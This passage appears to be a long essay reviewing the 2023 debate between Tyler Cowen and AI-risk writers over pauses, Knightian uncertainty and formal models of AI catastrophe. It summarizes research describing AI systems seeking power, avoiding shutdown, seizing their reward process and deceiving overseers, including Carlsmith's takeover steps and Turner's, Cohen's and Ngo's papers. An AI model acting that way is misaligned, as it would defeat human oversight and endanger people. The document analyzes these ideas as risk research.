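Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI, thought that much of this kind of quarrel was a misunderstanding about how people report their beliefs. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, which he posted on LessWrong on 3 April 2023, he distinguished two conventions for talking about unprecedented events. Under "inside view norms", a speaker reports what his model of the world implies. Under "Knightian norms", he first adjusts for flaws and gaps in the model that he can't identify. Someone who can't imagine any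 future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still put the chance at 10 or 30 percent because the subject is so obscure.

Ngo prefers the Knightian convention for subjects like this, mainly because people often ask the wrong question about the distant future. Someone in 1823 who tried to guess the fastest-moving science of 2023 would have considered every science he could think of and still missed computer science. A person a century ago who asked whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years might not have known how to classify humans who had become digital or merged with AIs.

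Two people who follow different conventions can misunderstand each other. When one says he is 90 percent sure AI will be catastrophic, the other may hear a claim to predict the future with 90 percent reliability and object that nobody can do that. They then argue about forecasting and never discuss the reasons for expecting catastrophe. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Yudkowsky.

He advises rationalists to describe their models where they can, for example by saying they see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive rather than that everyone is going to die. He says claims about the world itself should be loose enough to stay accurate if the speaker allowed for much more or less unknown error. Anyone who gives a number should also mention that it would change with a different view of Knightian uncertainty, which Alexander did not do when he gave his 33 percent.

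The part of Ngo's essay most useful for the dispute with Cowen may be a note at the end, where he says that people would ideally report three figures, for true, false and unknown. In practice they often add the unknown part to "false" and leave the burden of proof on whoever says "true". Ngo calls this unprincipled and admits to doing it himself. If someone gives 20 percent to extinction, 20 percent to survival and 60 percent to outcomes he can't model (again, invented numbers), he can report either a 20 or an 80 percent chance of extinction, depending on where he puts the unknown part. The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy is roughly the habit of always counting the unknown part as survival.

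Several commenters thought that Ngo had made the disagreement sound too shallow. One read Cowen's essay as saying that American civilization depends on taking an optimistic view of Knightian uncertainty and should keep doing what has worked. On that reading, Yudkowsky could soften "90 percent" to "at least 10 percent" without resolving his disagreement with Cowen, which is about whether people should reason about AI as they do about other technologies. Ngo granted that there were deep philosophical differences but doubted that they mattered much once people discussed AI in detail. He said he didn't know whether the misunderstanding with Cowen was avoidable.

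Another commenter said that being unable to predict AI made him more pessimistic, since it is hard to align a system when nobody can foresee even basic facts about it. Someone else added that doubting one's model is reassuring only if there are reasons for comfort when the model fails. This restates Alexander's objection in a better form, because it doesn't depend on a rule about 50 percent.

A commenter also objected that anyone who appeals to Knightian uncertainty should explain why it applies to this subject, and should not give confident numbers on others that look just as unpredictable. That is awkward for Cowen, who in 2018 gave odds on civilization collapsing within a thousand years. The commenter compared the problem to pinball. Nobody can predict the ball's path after more than a few bounces, but a skilled player who watches and keeps intervening can keep it in play for a long time.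 A supporter of Cowen could also use the comparison, since Cowen wanted people to fix problems as they appeared, but it holds only if no single early mistake is final.

Nate Soares then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and participants in the discussion cited his older essays. In them, he says that much of the advice from believers in Knightian uncertainty is good, such as expecting surprises and widening one's range of estimates, but that he already knew how to do these things with ordinary probabilities. If he is right, the term "Knightian uncertainty" adds nothing to careful estimation. Ngo said he had mixed feelings about the term, partly because it makes the uncertainty sound irreducible, but that it described a large part of what kept rationalists and others from understanding each other.

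Soares's own comment seems to have been about something else. Ngo had written that nearly all the unified cases for AI risk came from people who, like himself, were more sympathetic to mainstream machine-learning safety work. Soares replied with a list of six by Yudkowsky, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, and Soares himself, the earliest from 2001. Ngo answered that by a unified case he meant an attempt at a complete argument. He thought only Bostrom's *Superintelligence* clearly qualified, though the 2001 text, which he hadn't read, might too. He said the others were attempts to convey a handful of core intuitions.

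## Cowen's case that AI cannot be stopped, and his demand for a published model

Much of Cowen's answer to Alexander on 30 March was about whether anyone could still stop AI development. He wrote in *Thursday assorted links* that the pessimists' arguments were weakest on factual questions like this one. He argued that chatbots were hugely popular, cost little for each extra user, and had valuable business and military uses. Several institutions already had them. Ordinary people didn't find them "gross", as they do cloning, and he saw no chance that the Consumer Product Safety Commission would ban them.

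Cowen also reported "remarkably little panic about AGI in DC", and said this would not change even if everyone there read all the LessWrong posts. He doubted that the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law subsidizing American chip-making, would alter what China could do in the medium term, and thought it might even speed China up. He argued that other countries could build these systems too, since scaling up no longer looked so expensive and open-source models were spreading. He concluded that it was too late to stop AI.

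Most of this fairly described early 2023, and it makes a strong case that nobody was going to take GPT-4 away. But the pause letter was about models stronger than GPT-4, and Mowshowitz guessed that at most three companies (Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI with Microsoft) could train one within six months. A product's popularity is less of an obstacle to delaying its successor, which nobody has used yet, than to withdrawing the product itself.

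The public was also less relaxed about AI than officials in Washington. YouGov found that 69 percent of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It had first told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had asked for one, and Mowshowitz thought real support was lower.

### Alexander's comparison with climate change

According to Mowshowitz, Alexander compared AI with climate change in the reply he linked in *Open Thread 270*. Someone might argue that the world can't cut emissions because security officials care more about beating China, and China will go on burning coal. Alexander's point was that this is a real problem somebody has to solve, but it is no reason to give up on preventing warming, and it has no bearing on how much damage warming would do. He wanted to discuss the danger of AI separately from the difficulty of preventing it, and to consider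 each on its merits.

Mowshowitz thought Alexander and Cowen were talking past each other because they had read different things. Alexander reasons from a long canon of posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and his own blogs. Cowen draws on *Stubborn Attachments*, many years of blogging and interviews, work in a wide range of fields, and his sense of what officials in Washington think. In Mowshowitz's account, Cowen believes it is largely his critics' job to seek out such perspectives, while Alexander thinks they tell us little about what a highly capable AI would physically do.

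The climate comparison works well logically, but it is less encouraging in practice. Each tonne of carbon a country avoids emitting does a little good whatever other countries do, while holding back one AI laboratory may do no good if another builds the same system a few months later. Mowshowitz also noted that the climate problem had turned out easier than people feared, largely because solar, wind and other clean sources became competitive on price. He thought it would be wonderful if safe AI turned out to be competitive too, but nobody knew whether it would.

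### Whether rivals could agree to wait

In a Bloomberg column, Cowen treated a pause as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Mowshowitz objected that players who meet repeatedly do sometimes cooperate, and that an argument against all such agreements "proves too much". He also thought Cowen had misread the letter. Cowen asked what would happen to small projects that might be curing cancer, and Mowshowitz answered that they would continue because the letter did not cover them.

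Cowen's objection about enforcement is harder to dismiss. In *Time* that week, Yudkowsky had called for an international ban, backed by a willingness to destroy rogue data centres with airstrikes. Cowen asked whether that included data centres in Beijing or Tel Aviv. He thought that anyone whose argument led to that conclusion should radically re-examine its premises. That doesn't follow, since a danger can be real even if the only remedy anyone has proposed is terrible. But his question does show that a ban on AI would need the consent of the major powers, because nobody could safely impose it on them.

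Aschenbrenner gave a more careful version of Cowen's doubt. Cowen wrote on 30 March that Aschenbrenner "continues to be good on this topic". Aschenbrenner argued that an arms agreement is stable only if a country can't gain much by cheating. American and Soviet negotiators in the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme would not have given either a decisive advantage. When countries cut their arsenals close to zero, or when the technology is improving fast, a country that cheats can overtake the others. He thought this was true of AI, because better algorithms and chips made powerful models easier to build every year.

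He also expected a six-month pause to gain much less than six months, because laboratories would use the time to prepare a bigger training run. Alignment research, he thought, was going too slowly to benefit much. Since existing models were not yet catastrophically dangerous, he worried that a pause would make later warnings less credible and use up America's lead over China, which it could probably use only once. He could imagine a later moment, perhaps after an AI equivalent of the September 11 attacks, when a pause would be possible and useful.

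But Aschenbrenner did not accept Cowen's choice between stasis and taking the plunge. He recalled that the German health minister had said Covid was nothing to worry about, then days later had said it was inevitable, and had concluded both times that there was nothing to do. Aschenbrenner wanted an equivalent of Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid vaccines, with billions of dollars and the best machine-learning researchers working on alignment. Laboratories would also let independent auditors test each powerful model, and would hold back any that had catastrophic capabilities and failed the safety checks. This is probably the best reply to Cowen's argument from inevitability, because Aschenbrenner grants nearly all of Cowen's facts. If AI is coming anyway, the quality of the safety work matters more, and Cowen's brief support for alignment seems inadequate compared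 with a plan on this scale.

### What happened when someone did hold back

Within weeks, Mowshowitz thought he had evidence that AI development could be slowed. In *AI 8 People Can Do Reasonable Things*, from April 2023, he reported that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and that China had drafted rules for language models that would severely handicap its own developers. He wrote that people had kept saying neither would ever slow down, and "they just went ahead and did it."

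Neither example held up very well. OpenAI was busy getting more out of GPT-4, and it released GPT-5 in August 2025. China's final rules were considerably softer than the draft. The episode shows that a leading company or government may slow down for its own reasons, but not that two rivals would agree to do so.

The events of 2026 are a better test. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis of what it called a de facto licensing system. This is close to what Cowen had said the regulatory state would not do. The models were back on 1 July, though, so the government had shown that it could take a product off the market, but not that it could stop development or wanted to.

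Then on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic was continuing smaller-scale research, and other developers were continuing their work. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released stronger models that month.

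So Cowen was wrong to suggest that American institutions would never act against a popular AI product, but so far he has been right that one participant's restraint hardly slows the whole field. A more specific prediction of his has also held up well. In a Marginal Revolution post from early April 2023, he argued that voters and officials treat existential risk and foreign threats as the business of the national security establishment. The more people talked about doom, he thought, the more influence that establishment would gain over AI, and he doubted that the pessimists would like the result. Three years later the government used a national security tool, export controls. It's much less clear that talk of doom was the cause, since the models' growing military and commercial value would probably have drawn in national security officials anyway.

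### The paper Cowen wanted

Cowen raised a different complaint on 10 or 11 April, in Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023). He had asked GPT-4 for the leading paper on AGI risk in a leading refereed science journal, with "a formal model or calibration of some sort" showing the risk to be fairly high. GPT-4 named a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but added that the report had no formal calibration and the book was not a journal article. Cowen took this to mean no such paper existed. He had also asked a number of people who ought to know, and one of them immediately answered "zero".

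He added that he had never seen Alexander or Mowshowitz cite such a paper or complain about its absence, though on almost any other subject they would cite many refereed models. He thought that if the risk were 99 percent, or even 30 percent, somebody should be able to model its basic mechanics. He urged the pessimists to submit a paper to *Nature* or *Science*, post the referees' reports online if the journal rejected it, and then try a lesser journal. He granted that the lack of a paper did not make their claims wrong, but asked what a young person should infer from it.

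Cowen had looked at three papers and said that they were "not close to counting". One, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is a research agenda and doesn't try to estimate the risk. Another was an early version of Ngo's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. The third, Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, comes closest to what he wanted. Carlsmith breaks the danger by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, conditional on the ones before:

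| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can feasibly build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

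The product of these probabilities is about 5 percent, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Because the structure is explicit, a critic can see which number to dispute. But each number is Carlsmith's own judgment, and the model doesn't explain why AI systems would seek power or how people would respond, both of which an economist would want it to derive.

Cowen repeated the challenge in May on EconTalk, Russ Roberts's interview programme. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, quotes him as saying that Covid and climate change have many models, which people test against data, while after twenty years of worry about AGI "there isn't a single model done."

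That claim was too strong, and not only because of Carlsmith. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), a refereed conference paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, had proved that in a broad class of decision problems, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown. But the theorems are about perfectly optimal agents, which real systems are not. The paper also does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is, so it falls short of what Cowen had asked for in April.

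### Whether a model would help

Ngo replied in the comments of Cowen's April post, and Marginal Revolution ran his reply as a separate post. Ngo agreed that alignment researchers had not tried hard enough to present their arguments in formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk, an article in *AI Magazine* by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. It argues that a sufficiently advanced agent trained on rewards would probably seize control of the process that delivers them. But Ngo did not think a formal model would "shed much light". He wanted to establish misaligned, power-seeking AGI as a credible scientific hypothesis, and thought anyone who found it credible would make it a research priority whether they put the chance at 10 percent or 90.

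Readers of the Forum post disagreed about whether the request made sense. One called such a model a "pretense of knowledge", arguing that nobody knows which technical paths AI will take or what an AGI would want. The phrase is the title of the Nobel lecture by Hayek, Cowen's favourite authority. Another reader built a toy simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. He sent it to Cowen and reported that they agreed it was cool but not actual evidence.

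In a related discussion, someone pointed out that physicists can model a nuclear explosion, but nobody has an equation for whether Iran's leaders will decide to build a bomb, so governments consult experts and run war games. The reply was that Cowen probably wanted a model of the incentives facing laboratories, regulators, thieves and the AIs themselves, and that an economist wouldn't accept a survey of experts as a substitute. This seems right about Cowen, and such a model could be useful. For instance, it might show when competition would push laboratories to cut safety testing. But it couldn't produce a trustworthy probability of extinction without data on how superhuman systems behave.

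Cowen's demand is also hard to reconcile with his agnosticism. If nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, nobody can calibrate a model of them, so we should expect no such paper whether or not the danger is real. He could answer that he was only holding confident people to their own standard. That is a fair reply to someone who puts the risk at 99 percent, but it has much less force against Aschenbrenner's 5 percent. Cowen's own optimistic forecast also had no refereed model supporting it.

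Two later publications partly met Cowen's demand. Ngo's paper, written with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, passed peer review and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. The three assume that developers will train AGI much as they train current models, first on large amounts of data and then by rewarding behaviour that people approve of. They argue that such a system could learn to exploit its evaluators' mistakes, acquire goals that carry over to new situations in unintended ways, and seek power to pursue them. They support some of these steps with experiments on existing models but offer no formal model or overall probability.

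The economist Charles Jones supplied a formal model in *The AI Dilemma* (2023). In its simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year for as long as people use it, but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society chooses when to stop. It should continue as long as

g > δ × v,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts v at about 6. The gain of 10 percent then exceeds the loss of 6 percent, so society should begin. But v rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from further wealth, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

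How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption adds less to wellbeing. With logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society uses AI for 40 years. Consumption rises to about 55 times its starting level, and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. If wellbeing levels off somewhat faster, as many economists assume, society stops after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4 percent. Jones also finds that people should accept considerably more risk if AI would cure diseases, since they would then be weighing the lives it could save against the lives it puts at risk.

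This is the kind of model Cowen likes, but it takes the danger as given, and he had asked for a paper showing that the danger was high. It also bears on Ngo's reply, because the size of the risk matters a great deal to whether anyone should stop, even if scientists may have the same reason to study a 10 percent risk as a 90 percent one. In Jones's example, society should never start if the yearly risk is above about 1.7 percent.

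Mowshowitz instead wanted a short canonical explanation of the danger, with links to the sub-arguments so that readers could follow up their own doubts. Earlier in April he had written that short explanations are criticized for ignoring some objection and long ones for being too long. Such an explanation might have persuaded more people than a journal article, but it would not have met Cowen's demand that outside referees check the reasoning.

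### Later positions

By June 2023 Mowshowitz had begun to suspect that the arguments about AI did not explain the disagreement. He found the latest essays on AI by Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen far below their usual standard, and proposed an explanation in *The Dial of Progress*, which he discussed with Roberts on EconTalk in August. He suggested that they believe public debate has only one dial, running from progress to stagnation. They would then think that any warning about AI, however specific, also turns the dial down for housing, energy and medicine, and that supporters of progress must resist it. He had noticed something similar among opponents of the pause letter, who tended to raise every available objection at once, even when the objections had little to do with each other.

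The theory is sympathetic, and it comes from someone who wants the dial turned up on nearly everything else. But it is a guess about motives, and Cowen had given reasons that don't depend on it, above all China. A commenter objected that even someone who believed in the dial had no reason to cheer for AGI, because it would arrive within a decade or two whether or not people supported it.

Cowen's later remarks suggest that he does expect AI to be less disruptive than his critics do. In early 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth, and that April he said OpenAI's o3 model was already AGI. Someone who thinks AGI has arrived and that institutions will absorb it slowly has little reason to fear a sudden loss of control.

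Alexander set out his current views in *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He uses a more demanding definition of AGI, AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it an even chance of arriving by 2034. He sees a 20 percent chance that AI will want to eliminate humanity once it is too late to stop it. If that does not happen, he sees a 30 percent chance that something else will permanently curtail human potential, such as a dictatorship or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. The usual definition of existential risk covers both outcomes, which puts his total at 44 percent (20 plus 30 percent of the remaining 80), higher than his headline figure of 20 percent.

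He also now puts numbers on the question he set aside in 2023. He thinks that if America approached China about a pause today, the talks would have a 15 percent chance of producing a well-designed one. China is behind and would gain from delay, but China specialists in Washington call it a terrible negotiating partner, and he expects the Trump administration would bungle the talks. He sees a 40 percent chance of such an agreement at some point before it is too late, because a frightening accident or a new American government could change the politics.

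Talks may be worth trying even with a 15 percent chance of success, because neither country has to slow down until they succeed, so America would lose very little of its lead. Like Aschenbrenner, Alexander doubts that a complete stop could last, because small groups would eventually be able to race ahead. He prefers a monitored slowdown, and says he supports activism for a pause "nervously but committedly".

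Even without an agreement, Alexander thinks the risk differs by 20 percentage points between a company with an excellent, well-funded alignment team and one that treats safety as an afterthought. If that is roughly right, there would still be a great deal to decide even if Cowen is correct that nobody can stop AI. Alexander also takes up Cowen's old worry that a civilization that turns away from more intelligence might perish anyway. Over a thirty-year pause, he guesses there would be a 5 percent chance each of destruction by bioweapons, nuclear weapons and some slower social collapse, a total nearly as high as his figure for AI. He thinks a pause that long would probably still be worth it, and calls a five-year one a "no-brainer".
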